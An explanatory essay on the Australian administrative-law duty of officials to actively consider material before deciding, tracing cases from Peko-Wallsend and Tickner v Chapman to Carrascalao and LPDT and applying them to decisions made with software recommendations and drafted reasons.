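# The duty of officials to engage actively with a decision, and reliance on automated outputs

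## What courts review when an official decides

Australian statutes often require an official to consider something before making a decision, such as a person's written case for keeping a visa. The courts have held that the official must then really apply their mind to it, in what the courts call an active intellectual process. This requirement is part of administrative law, which controls how governments use their powers. It developed when ministers and public servants worked from paper files and staff summaries. Officials now also work from scores, recommendations and draft letters produced by software, and lawyers have to work out how the requirement applies when they do.

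Suppose an officer in a licensing department has the power to cancel a security guard's licence. The ninety-page file includes the guard's representations, the legal term for the case an affected person puts to the decision-maker. They are in a six-page letter that explains a conviction and asks for permission to keep working. A program's recommendation to cancel the licence appears above the file on the officer's screen. The system logs a signature fifty seconds after the officer opens the case.

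Haste is not itself a ground of review in Australia, even if most people would feel that something had gone wrong. The guard has to show that the officer broke a legal condition of the power, and the fifty seconds can only be evidence of that breach.

### Legality and merits

The officer can cancel a licence only because an Act of Parliament gives somebody the power to do so. Often the Act names a minister or the head of a department, who lawfully authorises a more junior official, called a delegate, to exercise the power. The Act states some conditions on the power, and courts read others into it.

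A person can challenge an unfavourable decision in two ways. In merits review, a reviewer, usually a tribunal, considers the matter afresh and may substitute a new decision. In judicial review, a court examines only whether the decision was lawful. Justice Brennan stated this limit in a 1990 High Court case, *Attorney-General (NSW) v Quin*, which the barrister Matt Black quotes in *Hearsay*, the journal of the Bar Association of Queensland: "the court has no jurisdiction simply to cure administrative injustice or error". A cancellation can therefore be lawful even if it is harsh, or unlawful even if it is sensible.

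LSJ (2026) reported a visa case that followed the usual path. On 12 May 2025 a minister's delegate cancelled a man's visa because he failed the character test. On 22 July the Administrative Review Tribunal, the federal merits review body, affirmed the decision. He then went to the Federal Court on five grounds, including that the Tribunal had failed to consider something it had to take into account. The dispute was by then about the Tribunal's reasoning, so the speed of the original delegate would hardly have mattered. The guard's fifty seconds therefore matter most where the Act offers no merits review. Where the Act does offer it, a federal court may refuse to hear a person who has not used it, as Black notes.

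### Errors that undo a decision

In *LPDT v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship, Migrant Services and Multicultural Affairs* (2024), the High Court of Australia gave the current account of what makes a decision unlawful. A jurisdictional error is a breach of an express or implied condition of the power to decide, where the breach leaves the decision without legal force. The decision still exists as a fact, but in law it is "no decision at all". The Court's examples include misunderstanding the law, asking the wrong question, ignoring relevant material and denying a fair hearing, and it said there could be other categories.

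Most errors have this effect only if they are material, meaning they could have affected the result. Administrative Law Matters' *New Material* recounts that the High Court's judges had disagreed for years, sometimes directly, about how to apply that requirement. In *LPDT*, all seven judges agreed on guidance for applying it.

The appellant was a Vietnamese national who had lived in Australia since 1997 and had several drug convictions. The law required that his visa be cancelled, and he asked to have it back. The tribunal that heard his case had to follow Direction 90, a ministerial instruction on what to weigh. One paragraph of the direction listed types of crime that the government and the community view very seriously. The tribunal counted that paragraph strongly against him, although none of his crimes was on the list. It also found that he had reoffended after a formal warning, but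 the Full Federal Court could find "not a skerrick of evidence" for this. The court still dismissed his appeal because it saw no realistic possibility that he would have got a better result without these mistakes.

The High Court of Australia reversed that ruling. An applicant has to show that the decision "could, not would" realistically have been different without the error. The court described this threshold as neither demanding nor onerous, but a fanciful or improbable possibility is not enough. A court may not reconstruct the decision-maker's reasoning to show how it might have reached the same result through better reasoning. Once the applicant has shown a realistic possibility, the government needs a basis for concluding that the outcome would inevitably have been the same. A few errors need no such inquiry. Bias is jurisdictional whatever its effect, and a result that no reasonable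 person could reach is necessarily material.

Suppose the guard proves that the officer never read the letter. The department will want to argue that the program was right and that a careful officer would have cancelled the licence anyway. After *LPDT*, that argument should seldom succeed where the officer had to weigh different factors. Justice Beech-Jones explained in a separate judgment that a court could be sure of the same outcome only by doing the weighing itself, which it may not do. The department has a better chance if the Act left nothing to weigh. If the Act required cancellation after any conviction for assault, and the guard has one, the letter could not have changed the result.

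### Failure to consider and its neighbours

The guard's most obvious complaint, that the officer did not consider the letter, succeeds only if the law required the officer to consider it. The High Court set that limit in *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs and another v Peko-Wallsend Limited and others* (1986). A consideration is a mandatory relevant consideration if the Act expressly requires the decision-maker to take it into account, or if the court finds that requirement implied in the Act's subject-matter, scope and purpose. A thoughtful officer would look at many things that are not mandatory in this sense.

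A minister's direction can also oblige an official to consider a matter, if the Act makes the direction binding. The Federal Court of Australia dealt with one such direction, Direction 99, in a visa appeal by a Mr Nguyen. A tribunal that left out the matters specified in Direction 99 would have failed to perform the task the law gave it. Between 1986 and 1995, the courts began to decide how much thought it takes to "consider" such a matter.

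Failure to consider sits among several related grounds, and people confuse them easily because one set of facts can support more than one. Many appear in section 5 of the *Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977*, the federal statute that sets out grounds for challenging many government decisions. The Federal Register of Legislation shows it in force, with a compilation dated September 2026. The guard's case could take any of these forms:

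| Ground | What the official does wrong | What it could look like with software |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to consider | Leaves out a matter that the law obliges them to weigh | The officer reads the recommendation and never opens the guard's letter |
| Unlawful delegation | Lets someone or something without the power make the decision | The program cancels licences by itself, though the Act gives the power only to the department's head and delegates |
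| Acting under dictation | Holds the power but obeys somebody else | A manager tells officers to sign whatever the program recommends |
| Fettering a discretion | Applies a policy rigidly, without regard to the particular case | Every guard who scores above 70 loses the licence, and officers make no exceptions |
| Legal unreasonableness | Exercises the power as no reasonable person could | The officer adopts a recommendation that rests on a conviction which, on the face of the file, belongs to another person of the same name |
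| Procedural unfairness | Denies the person a fair hearing, or is biased | The score depends on a police record that the guard never saw and could not answer |

Some of these grounds, such as delegation, are hard to apply to software. In *A New ‘Machinery of Government’?*, written while he was Ombudsman of New South Wales, Paul Miller (2023) argues that nobody can delegate a statutory function to a machine, because only a legal person can hold one. The *Carltona* principle, named after a 1943 English case, does sometimes let the holder of a power act through others, because nobody could do all the work alone. Miller thinks this reasoning might extend to some uses of software, but he notes that the principle rests on necessity, so it is not enough that a program would be quicker.

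Dictation is difficult to argue for a different reason. The 1977 Act describes it as exercising a personal discretion "at the direction or behest of another person", and a program is not a person. A guard who suspects that the officer simply followed the program's output would do better to look for evidence that a manager told officers to follow it, or to argue that the department had turned the program's threshold into a rigid rule.

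On procedural fairness, the lawyers Johnson and Harradine (2024), in *The adequacy of judicial review*, advise agencies to tell people when a machine has made or materially contributed to a decision, before that decision is final. They offer this as good practice and as a way to defend against a later challenge, not as a settled rule. Miller leaves open whether a program whose errors fall more heavily on one group breaches the rule against bias, but notes that such a program may produce unlawful decisions for other reasons, such as taking irrelevant considerations into account.

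### What the software leaves to the person

The complaint that fits best depends a good deal on what the software did. The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal bills, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025) give almost the same list of uses: making decisions, recommending them, supporting the person who makes them, summarising material and finding facts. Neither list includes writing the reasons for a decision, which language models now make easy. Four roles are enough to examine what is left for a human mind to do.

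When an automated system makes a decision, no person exercises judgement at that point, and the Office of Parliamentary Counsel requires express authority in legislation for such decisions. The legislation usually includes a deeming provision, which treats the system's decision as that of a named office-holder.

A system may instead give the officer a recommendation or score, as in the guard's case. The officer still makes the final decision, at least formally. Miller warns that putting a "human-on-top" of the process does not make it lawful. One of his tests is whether the process gives officers enough time to think about the output and the individual's circumstances, and whether they take that time. He also asks whether officers can reject the output, and whether they ever do.

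When a system summarises the material for a decision, the officer may think carefully about the summary and still miss a mandatory consideration because the summary omitted it. Data matching can raise the same problem when the officer receives its results as established facts.

The last role is drafting reasons, which raises a problem of evidence. In *LPDT*, the applicant needed only the statement of reasons to prove how the tribunal had reasoned. Black's paper in *Hearsay* cites a 1990 judgment which explains that courts trust such statements because the decision-maker prepared them under a statutory duty to give a true account. A program's draft is not prepared by the decision-maker under that duty, and it may describe careful reasoning that never took place. If an officer signs the draft in fifty seconds, the court has a fairly poor record of what the officer thought.

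An official's role on paper can differ from their role in practice. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) explains in notes on Australia's aged care scheme that human delegates decide the classification level for an older person's services. However, an algorithm in the Integrated Assessment Tool assigns the classification for home support. The assessor who visits the person cannot change it, even when, as Liao reports, they judge it to be clinically wrong. Early guidance had promised a power to override. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, Senator David Pocock asked officials at an inquiry what the point of the assessors was.

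The delegates are not necessarily fettering a discretion. According to the same departmental notes, they must classify people using criteria, methods or procedures that the rules prescribe. If the rules validly fix the whole method, the delegates may have no discretion to fetter, and a challenge would have to target the rules themselves or the information entered into the tool.

The kind of power matters as much as the software. Some powers have fixed criteria, so the facts determine the result. Two officers who get the facts and the law right will agree, and a program that also gets them right deprives no one of anything. Other powers involve discretion, which the Commonwealth Ombudsman identifies by words such as "may", a choice between several options, or broad standards such as the public interest. After establishing the facts, the decision-maker still has to choose how much weight to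 give each factor. Parliament left that choice open, so an official who uses a formula to settle it is making a rule that Parliament decided not to make.

For this reason, the Administrative Review Council, a former federal advisory body, concluded in 2004 that automated systems that make decisions are generally suitable only for non-discretionary ones. According to the Ombudsman, the courts have not settled whether a person must exercise every discretion personally, and agencies should not automate a discretion without independent legal advice. The line between discretionary and non-discretionary decisions is also less clear than it looks because, as Miller observes, rules that seem black and white can have a nuanced scope.

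Still, the difference affects whether fifty seconds is long enough. If the Act required the officer to cancel a licence whenever a first-aid certificate had lapsed, fifty seconds would be plenty of time to check a date, and it would hardly matter that a program had checked it first. If the Act lets the officer cancel because the guard is no longer a "fit and proper person", somebody has to read six pages about a conviction and decide how much weight to give them, and the time recorded in the log is barely enough to read the first page.

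## 1986 to 1995: how "considering" came to require active thought

The rule that an official who overlooks a matter breaks the law only if he was bound to consider it comes from *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs and another v Peko-Wallsend Limited and others*, a High Court case about uranium. The minister had never heard of the letters he should have considered, and the court had to address that too.

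### A deposit missing from the brief

Peko-Wallsend Ltd, a mining company, and its partners had found a rich uranium deposit called Ranger 68 in the Alligator Rivers region of the Northern Territory. Aboriginal groups were claiming land in the same region under the *Aboriginal Land Rights (Northern Territory) Act 1976*. Wentworth (1986), in *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend Ltd*, explains that a commissioner first held a public inquiry to identify the traditional owners. The commissioner's report also had to comment on the detriment that a land grant might cause to other people. The federal Minister for Aboriginal Affairs then decided whether the land should go to a trust for the traditional owners' benefit. Peko stood to lose a great deal, because traditional owners could veto further exploration or mining.

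Peko damaged its own case at the inquiry. Its witness did not disclose the exact position of Ranger 68, and his vague answers suggested that it lay in the middle of an area called the Barote block, when it was in the far eastern corner. In July 1981 the commissioner, Justice Toohey, recommended a grant that included that corner. He thought the harm to Peko would be smaller because only the eastern prospects fell inside the recommended land.

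Peko then wrote urgently to the minister, Senator Baume, giving the true location and asking him to leave the deposit out of the grant. Baume went ahead with the grant but deferred his decision on nine blocks for which Peko had applied for leases. Peko also contacted Baume's successor, Wilson. After a change of government in March 1983, a third minister, Holding, took over, and his department gave him a summary of the land claims awaiting a decision. The summary did not mention Ranger 68, its value or anything Peko had sent in since the inquiry. Holding approved the grant of the remaining blocks.

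All five High Court judges held that the minister's decision could not stand. The section that gave him his power did not list detriment, so they first had to find that it was a mandatory consideration. Justice Mason inferred this from the commissioner's obligation to comment on detriment. He reasoned that Parliament was unlikely to have required an analysis of the harm to others if the minister could then ignore it. Mason also held that the minister had to use the most current material available to him, which included Peko's correction.

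The remaining issue was Holding's ignorance. Chief Justice Gibbs and Justice Brennan treated a minister as knowing what the department knows, and Wentworth reads Mason as assuming the same. Brennan relied on the English judge Lord Diplock, who had said that the collective knowledge of a department's civil servants counts as the minister's own. A department's job includes analysing and condensing papers for the minister. If it leaves out an important fact that the minister is bound to consider, the minister's ignorance of that fact is no defence.

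Under this rule, the letters counted as being before the minister because his department held them, which helped Peko. But the department's knowledge of the letters did not count as the minister thinking about them. If it had, he would have won.

### Weight and summaries

Mason summed up the law in five propositions. The first two limit the ground to matters that the Act requires the official to consider. Leaving out such a matter does not make the decision unlawful if the matter was too insignificant to have materially affected the outcome. The official, not the court, generally decides how much weight to give each matter. These propositions also apply to ministers, who may be entitled to take broader policy into account as well.

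Mason allowed a narrow exception on weight. A court may intervene where an official has given far too much weight to something trivial, or none to something important, but he preferred to treat such cases as legal unreasonableness. A judge's preference for a different result is not enough.

According to Wentworth, Brennan accepted that a minister could give Peko's loss no weight at all on broad policy grounds, provided the minister first considered the significant information about it. He also thought Holding was entitled to disregard the letters, because Peko had no adequate reason for keeping the location from the inquiry. But Holding never decided to disregard them, because he did not know they existed. On Brennan's reasoning, the same grant could have been lawful if Holding had known about Ranger 68 and decided it made no difference.

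In *Peko-Wallsend*, Gibbs said that a minister could reasonably rely on a departmental summary of the relevant facts. The summary had to include every material fact that the minister was bound to consider, except those that were "insignificant or insubstantial". Brennan said that officials must bring to mind the "salient facts which gave shape and substance to the matter", but need not consider every minor detail.

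A minister who relies on a summary therefore fails to consider any salient fact it omits, however carefully they read it. *Peko-Wallsend* did not have to decide how much thought a minister must give to a fact that the summary includes.

### The official with a policy

An official can also have all the relevant papers and still give a case no real thought, because a departmental policy already determines the outcome. The Federal Court judgment *No. NSW G322 of 1985* (Burchett, 1986) dealt with a refusal of this kind. Vatchai Chumbairux, who came from Thailand, had married in Australia in 1981 and applied to stay. Under its policy, the department would not consider granting residence unless the marriage was genuine and "on-going". It refused him in June 1983, after his wife told an interviewer that the marriage was not continuing.

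A review panel postponed his case because it thought he had not had a fair chance to argue it. It told the department to explain another provision to him, under which compassionate circumstances could count, and to invite evidence that the marriage had survived. The department did neither. It sent a telegram about the next hearing to an address he had left, and the telegram reached him too late. The panel seems not to have known any of this, and it recommended refusal partly because he had "failed to meet the Panel".

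Two years later an official wrote in a statement of reasons that "there was no reason not to apply the policy in this case". That sentence implies somebody had looked for one. Burchett held that such a formula did not bind the court when the department's reasoning and actions showed that it had applied the policy without regard to the merits. He set the decisions aside.

In 1987 Justice Gummow, then on the Federal Court, dealt with the same ground of review in *Khan v Minister for Immigration and Ethnic Affairs*. He required the decision-maker to give "proper, genuine and realistic consideration" to the merits of the case, and to be ready to depart from policy where the case called for it. Donnelly's *A Critique of Carrascalao* (2018) traces the quoted phrase to this judgment.

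In that setting the three adjectives have a fairly modest meaning. They describe an official who may well follow a policy but has looked at the particular case and could still be persuaded to make an exception. An official who has ruled out exceptions in advance considers the case only in form, even if they read the file. In this original use, the adjectives give a judge no basis for grading the quality of the official's reasoning.

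Outside policy disputes, however, a judge could easily use the words "proper" and "realistic" to assess the quality of an official's work. Later courts worried about this. In *Minister for Immigration and Citizenship v SZJSS* (2010), French, Gummow and colleagues reversed a ruling that had rested partly on the formula.

### A bridge to Hindmarsh Island

The phrase "active intellectual process" comes from the Federal Court of Australia's decision in *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), where the word "considered" appeared in the Act. The case concerned Hindmarsh Island, called Kumarangk in the local Aboriginal language, in the lower Murray River in South Australia. Cars could reach the island only by ferry from Goolwa. The Chapman family was building a marina there, and the plans included a bridge.

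Protests stopped the first site works in October 1993. In December the Aboriginal Legal Rights Movement asked the federal Minister for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Affairs, Robert Tickner, to protect two large camp sites near the bridge approaches and other sites on the island. In April and May 1994 the Movement also wrote to him that the channel and the island had sacred meanings for the Ngarrindjeri people, concerning the creation and renewal of life, and eleven Ngarrindjeri women sent him a memo headed "Womens' Business", which described the site as very sacred to the women.

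The *Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Heritage Protection Act 1984* allowed the minister to prohibit the bridge, but section 10 required him first to nominate a person to report on the area. That person had to advertise for representations from the public and attach them to the report. The minister could make a declaration only once he had "considered the report and any representations attached to the report", and the Act did not let him delegate the task. Anyone who breached a declaration could face up to five years in prison.

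Tickner had already made an emergency declaration, which would expire on 10 July 1994. He nominated a law professor, Cheryl Saunders, to write the report, and she received more than 400 representations. One included a report by an anthropologist, Deane Fergie, with two appendices that set out the women's tradition in detail. The appendices came in sealed envelopes with a warning that men should not read them.

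The final report and the representations reached Tickner's Canberra office on the morning of Friday 8 July. Tickner was in or near Sydney and had received by fax a draft of the Saunders report, a representation from a state minister and Fergie's report without the appendices. An adviser, Ms Kee, went through the material in Canberra, though it emerged later that she had not read all of it. She opened the envelopes and assured Tickner that their contents supported what Saunders had written. She also told him that the report reflected the matters raised in the representations. At about 11.15 on Saturday morning he made a declaration that prohibited the bridge for 25 years unless he consented to it.

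The Chapmans and two other opponents of the ban went to court. The trial judge, Justice O'Loughlin, found that Tickner had not considered the representations at all. The minister's diary for the Friday was full. His first statement of reasons did not mention the representations, and a brief from a federal agency had told him only that they should be "received and acknowledged". Ms Kee testified for about three days, and the judge found her account of her discussions with the minister "vague and nebulous". Justice Kiefel, one of the three appeal judges, did not think any of these facts was conclusive on its own. The full diary is much the same kind of evidence as the guard's fifty seconds, and here a good deal of other evidence supported it.

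Tickner's lawyers argued that he had considered the representations by reading the Saunders report and discussing them with an adviser who had read them. They did not claim that he had read them all himself. The appeal judges all rejected this argument, but they wrote separately and differed slightly on what staff may do.

### What the three judges required

Chief Justice Black began with the dictionary definition of "consider", which is to fix the mind on something and give it attentive thought. He then wrote that considering a document involves "an active intellectual process directed at that representation or submission". The words after "process" mattered as much as the famous ones before them, because Tickner had thought about the bridge and read the Saunders report about it but had not directed his mind at the representations. The Act required him to consider both the report and the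 representations, however well or badly the report reflected them.

He accepted that staff could still sort representations into categories, put identical ones together, check technical documents and summarise legal or financial material. He did not rule out that some representations could be summarised effectively, but others needed personal reading, such as those that made their point with photographs. The effort each representation required would depend on its length, content and relevance. Urgency did not reduce the duty, because nothing suggested that every case under the Act would be urgent.

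Justice Burchett, who had decided the Chumbairux case nine years earlier, thought the minister had to apply his own mind to the issues that the documents raised. The minister had to understand the facts in them and the arguments that people built on those facts, and then evaluate both. Staff could help him understand the material but could not evaluate it for him, and Burchett thought Ms Kee had done so. By telephone, she gave the minister her own judgement of the representations and of whether Saunders had reached sound conclusions about them. A minister who is told only that the report covers everything learns his adviser's opinion but very little about what 400 people wrote.

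Burchett also explained why the minister could not rely on what Gibbs had said about summaries in 1986. Gibbs was dealing with an Act that let the minister delegate his powers, and he still insisted that the summary include the material facts. The heritage Act expressly required this minister to consider these documents himself. Burchett wrote that if this was a heavy burden, Parliament had imposed it, probably because the power could override citizens' major interests and rights.

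Justice Kiefel described the task in similar terms. The minister had to bring his mind to bear on the facts, arguments and opinions in the representations, and to appreciate who was putting them forward. He could then sift them and give them whatever weight he thought right. But he had to know what they contained, and she held that he could not learn this from a "mere summary", because he would then be considering "someone else's view of them".

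This sounds stricter than Black's position, but later in her reasons Kiefel accepted that the minister need not personally read each representation if staff gave him a full account of the contents. She seems to have been distinguishing a shortened version, which reflects somebody's choice of what matters, from an account complete enough for the minister to choose for himself. The two are hard to tell apart, since even a full account of 400 submissions involves some selection. All three judges agreed that staff could help the minister learn what people had written, but that he could not adopt an adviser's opinion in place of his own.

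In 2022 and again in 2024, the High Court considered how far this reasoning applies to other Acts. Black tied the strictness to the heritage Act. He accepted the general rule that ministers need not do everything personally, but thought the express words of section 10 created a more precise duty than the one in *Peko-Wallsend*.

### The sealed envelopes

The confidential appendices raised the hardest question in the case, although O'Loughlin had already found the decision invalid on other grounds. Tickner had left Ms Kee to read them, out of respect for the women's request. Yet the women's tradition was central to the Saunders report, and O'Loughlin found that Tickner had relied on it heavily in banning the bridge, without knowing its details.

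The appeal judges held that the appendices were part of a representation and that the Act made no exception for secret material. Black acknowledged the tension between Aboriginal tradition and the demands of public decision-making. He thought it very important that Aboriginal people and their advisers know the rule in advance, so that they could decide how much to disclose. Kiefel pointed out that the women had given the information to Saunders to influence the minister's decision, so in her view a court could not be asked to keep it from the minister.

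Burchett thought Tickner could have asked the Prime Minister to appoint a woman to act in his place while she considered the report and the representations. The law required whoever made the decision to consider the material personally, but that person did not have to be Tickner. Ms Kee could read the appendices, but she had no power to make the declaration.

None of the judges ruled on whether the tradition was genuine. A South Australian royal commission was then investigating allegations that it was fabricated, and Kiefel stressed that the good faith of those involved was not before the court.

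The minister also lost on a second ground. Saunders's public notice had referred only to significant areas "in the vicinity of" Goolwa and the island, so readers could not tell what land was in question or what threatened it. Tickner could have corrected the failure to consider the representations by considering them, but the defective notice meant the whole process had to start again.

### The test at the end of 1995

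Read together, these four cases gave a court the following steps for deciding whether an official had considered something:

1. The court reads the Act to see whether the official had to consider the material. The duty may be express, as it was for the representations about the bridge, or implied, as it was for the harm to Peko.
2. It then asks who had to do the considering. Where the Act forbids delegation, staff may assist the named person but may not take over the task.
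3. That person must know what the material contains. Under *Peko-Wallsend* a summary will do if it includes every salient fact. Under an Act like the one in *Tickner*, the person needs a full account of each representation, and must look personally at any whose meaning a summary would lose.
4. The person must think about the material and reach their own view. Adopting an adviser's assessment does not satisfy this step, and neither does applying a policy with no willingness to make an exception.
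5. The person decides how much weight the material deserves, which may be none. A court can interfere with that choice only in an extreme case, usually on the ground of unreasonableness.
6. If the official overlooked something, the court asks whether it was significant enough to have affected the decision. In *Tickner v Chapman* the judges did not examine whether any particular representation would have changed the minister's mind. The Act made considering them a condition of the power, and he had not met it.

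## 1996 to 2022: the limits of the test and how a failure is proved

After *Tickner v Chapman*, almost anybody who lost before an official could complain that the official had looked at their case without properly thinking about it. Judges had to decide how closely they could examine an official's thinking without making the decision themselves, and what counted as proof. A court cannot observe a minister's thinking directly, and in several of the leading cases the minister gave no evidence.

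### The fear of a general warrant

In *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), the Federal Court of Australia went through the earlier warnings before applying the test. One came from *Wu Shan Liang* (1996), in which the High Court told judges not to read an official's reasons "minutely and finely with an eye keenly attuned to the perception of error".

In *Anthonypillai* (2001), three Federal Court judges objected to the formula "proper, genuine and realistic consideration" itself. They thought its words were so indefinite and subjective that a judge could use them to examine the merits of any tribunal's decision. The formula could then become "a kind of general warrant", like the old warrants that let officers search a house without naming what they were looking for.

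For example, an Act might require a tribunal to consider a man's family ties, and the tribunal might mention his elderly mother in one sentence and give her no weight. A judge can decide whether the tribunal considered her without forming a view on how much weight she should have. But if the judge must decide whether it considered her "realistically", the answer will probably depend on that weight, which Parliament left to the tribunal.

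In *SZJSS* (2010), the High Court referred with apparent approval to a similar warning by Justice Basten of the New South Wales Court of Appeal. In *Ayoub* (2015), the Federal Court repeated the "general warrant" warning for cases where an applicant adds the formula to a complaint about a mandatory relevant consideration.

The judges in *Carrascalao* accepted all of this and still ruled against the minister. They said they were reviewing the process that led to the decisions, and had formed no view on whether the two men should keep their visas. Justice Mortimer went further in the Federal Court of Australia's *Stambe v Minister for Health* (2019), reasoning that the separation of powers under the Constitution keeps judges out of the merits but also gives them the job of supervising whether officials act lawfully. A court can therefore check whether a minister considered what the law required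 without taking over the minister's decision.

This reply is convincing when the evidence comes from outside the official's reasoning, such as a full diary or an envelope that the minister never opened. It is weaker when the court has only the written reasons. A judge then has to decide whether a sentence or two shows enough thought, which is hard without some idea of how much thought the matter deserved. The High Court divided on this question in 2022.

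### Read, identify, understand and evaluate

In *Plaintiff M1/2021 v Minister for Home Affairs* (2022), the High Court of Australia heard a case brought by a citizen of South Sudan who had come to Australia in 2006 on a humanitarian visa. In 2017 a court sentenced him to twelve months in prison for two assaults, and the Migration Act required that his visa be cancelled. The Act also allowed him to make representations, and a delegate could restore the visa if there was "another reason" to do so. He wrote that he would face persecution, torture and death if Australia sent him back. He also relied on non-refoulement, the international rule against returning people to places where they face persecution or other serious harm.

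The delegate declined to decide whether Australia owed him any such obligation. The man could still apply for a protection visa, the visa for refugees, and an officer would assess the point then. By the time the case reached the High Court, both sides agreed that the delegate had to consider what the man had written, but they disagreed about how.

Four judges, in a joint judgment, held that the delegate had to "read, identify, understand and evaluate" the representations. These four verbs are more specific than "active intellectual process". The official has to know what the person wrote, pick out the claims in it, understand them and assess how much they matter to the decision. As in *Peko-Wallsend*, the official still decides how much weight to give them.

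The majority also allowed the delegate to postpone part of the work. Parliament had created a specific process for protection claims, and the barrister Emma Dunlop records in *Plaintiff M1/2021 v Minister for Home Affairs* that the majority saw this as a "reasonable and rational justification" for giving the non-refoulement point no weight. International obligations that Parliament had not enacted were not mandatory relevant considerations. But the majority added that a person may rely on the danger itself, apart from any treaty, as a reason for getting the visa back, and the delegate may then have to take the alleged facts into account. The majority thought this delegate had done enough by accepting that the man would face hardship from tribal conflicts.

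The court also warned about older labels such as "active intellectual process". According to a case digest by Aisles, these must be "understood in their proper context", because they carry the danger the Federal Court had described as a general warrant. The court did not abolish the labels, and judges still use them. But an applicant now does better to say which of the four verbs the official failed to carry out, and on which part of the representations.

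Justice Gageler agreed with the majority's reasoning but found the main question too abstract to answer. Justices Edelman and Gleeson dissented. Edelman did not accept that a delegate can consider a representation by deciding, after thought, not to consider it. He called the reference to hardship "no more than a passing euphemism" for what the man had said would happen to him. Honnery (2022), in *Justice deferred*, a critical commentary on the case, highlights Edelman's observation that the delegate's reasons ran to 69 substantive paragraphs but contained fewer words about hardship than about how long the man had worked in the meat industry. Gleeson thought the finding of hardship was unrelated to the man's claims and might have come from a template.

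All seven judges read the same document, but the majority concluded that the delegate had understood the claim and sent it to the right place, while the dissenters concluded that the delegate had avoided it. The dissenters have the stronger argument on whether "hardship" is a fair description of being tortured and killed. The majority's position is easier to defend on the legal question of non-refoulement, because the delegate gave a reason for leaving that question to somebody else.

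When he applied for the protection visa, an officer made the deferred assessment and accepted that he faced a real chance of destitution, extortion, kidnapping and possibly death. The officer still refused the application, because the Act denies the visa to people whom the minister considers dangerous after a particularly serious crime. Honnery counted at least 215 people who applied for protection visas after losing a request like his, and found no record that any of them had received one.

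### Who has to prove it

The person who challenges a decision has to prove that the official did not consider the material. The judges in *Carrascalao* said that a court will not lightly make such a finding and needs clear evidence for it. This is hard to provide for someone who was not present when the minister made the decision.

Courts deal with the difficulty by inferring what is probable from proved facts, such as the time an email arrived. A conclusion that no proved fact supports is speculation, and a court may not act on it, however plausible it sounds.

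A minister's failure to give evidence can strengthen an inference that other evidence supports, but it cannot make up for a lack of such evidence. Under the rule in *Jones v Dunkel*, a 1959 High Court case, a court may draw an available inference more confidently when the person who could contradict it does not testify and the absence is unexplained. Applicants can ask the court to draw inferences from a minister's failure to give evidence, and also to issue subpoenas to the minister or others. The catchwords of the Federal Court of Australia's *Chetcuti v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* refer to both requests.

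A 1996 appeal known as the *Douglas* case arose under the same heritage Act as *Tickner*, and the minister again had to consider representations personally. The court concluded that he had not, mainly because he lacked the opportunity to read them. Reading them would have taken some days, and he had a few days at most. They were in his office, and there was no evidence that he was there until the day before he made the declaration. His adviser had read them but had not discussed them with him. The trial judge adjourned the case so that the minister could provide more evidence, but he provided none, which made the court's conclusion safer.

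### Forty-three minutes

*Carrascalao* is the leading case on the time an official spends on a decision, because the judges could use the emails to reconstruct an evening almost minute by minute. Mr Carrascalao had come from East Timor at seven and lived in Australia for 41 years. Mr Taulahi had come from Tonga at twelve. The immigration minister had cancelled both men's visas, partly because of their links to motorcycle gangs. At 4.15 pm on 14 December 2016, the Full Court set the cancellations aside and ordered the men's immediate release.

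The department had expected to lose. The day before, an official had told the prison holding Taulahi that the department would probably "re-cancel" his visa and detain him again. Staff finished the new papers after the judgment came out and emailed them to the minister's Brisbane office, Carrascalao's at 7.37 pm and Taulahi's at 7.43 pm. At 7.49 pm one of the minister's staff texted the department: "I should have it sorted in 40 min". The minister cancelled Taulahi's visa at 8.18 pm and Carrascalao's at 8.25 pm.

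The judges allowed five minutes for printing and collating each set of papers. On that assumption, the minister could have seen Carrascalao's file from 7.42 pm and Taulahi's from 7.48 pm. He therefore had at most 30 minutes for Taulahi, up to 8.18 pm. If he spent all 30 on Taulahi, he had 13 minutes for Carrascalao, six before Taulahi's papers arrived and seven after he had signed them. He had at most 43 minutes for both files, however he divided the time.

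The time per page follows from the judges' figures. The "core papers" are the department's submission and the draft statement of reasons, without the attachments.

| | Taulahi | Carrascalao | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file | about 330 pages | about 370 pages | about 700 pages |
| Core papers | 22 pages | 19 pages | 41 pages |
| Most time available | 30 minutes | 13 minutes | 43 minutes |
| Time per page, whole file | 5.5 seconds | 2.1 seconds | 3.7 seconds |
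| Time per page, core papers | 82 seconds | 41 seconds | 63 seconds |

The minister cannot have read everything, because he would have had to read each page in four seconds. He said that he was entitled to rely on the department's summaries and that he remembered the cases from his earlier decisions. If he read only the core papers, he had about a minute for each page, which is enough for a quick reader.

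The judges accepted that the minister could use summaries, subject to conditions, and that his familiarity with the cases was relevant. They still thought 43 minutes was too short for him to read and understand each submission, decide whether he needed to look at the attachments to which the department had specifically directed him, check two detailed statements of reasons and fill in several pages by hand. His earlier decisions were seven or eight months old, and this time he was not relying on the confidential information he had used before. The two men had no right to a hearing, and a later request to restore their visas could deal only with whether they passed the character test. Because the law gave the decision to the minister alone, they had little protection beyond his own attention to their cases.

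The draft reasons made his position worse. They said repeatedly that he had "noted", "considered" or "accepted" something, and he signed them unaltered. Rather than treating these words as mere formulas, the judges took each one to describe a state of mind that would have taken some time to form, and there was not enough time for so many. He may sincerely have believed that he had given everything full consideration, but his belief did not settle whether he had. Neither he nor his chief of staff gave evidence.

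A department official had also instructed colleagues that the minister should see only final versions of the submissions. The judges inferred that he had not read drafts earlier in the day, so his time to consider the submissions began when the emails arrived.

### Why a short time does not decide the matter

The time a minister spent on a decision is evidence of a failure only when compared with the work the law required. The same judges, considering the same 13 minutes, rejected another of Carrascalao's complaints. His solicitor had sent a letter that afternoon saying that Carrascalao had left the gang, with two supporting letters of a page and a half each. Carrascalao argued that the minister had acknowledged this material without really considering it. The department had summarised it, and he did not say that the summary was inaccurate or incomplete. The judges held that he had not proved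 his claim, because a busy person can consider a few pages in a few minutes.

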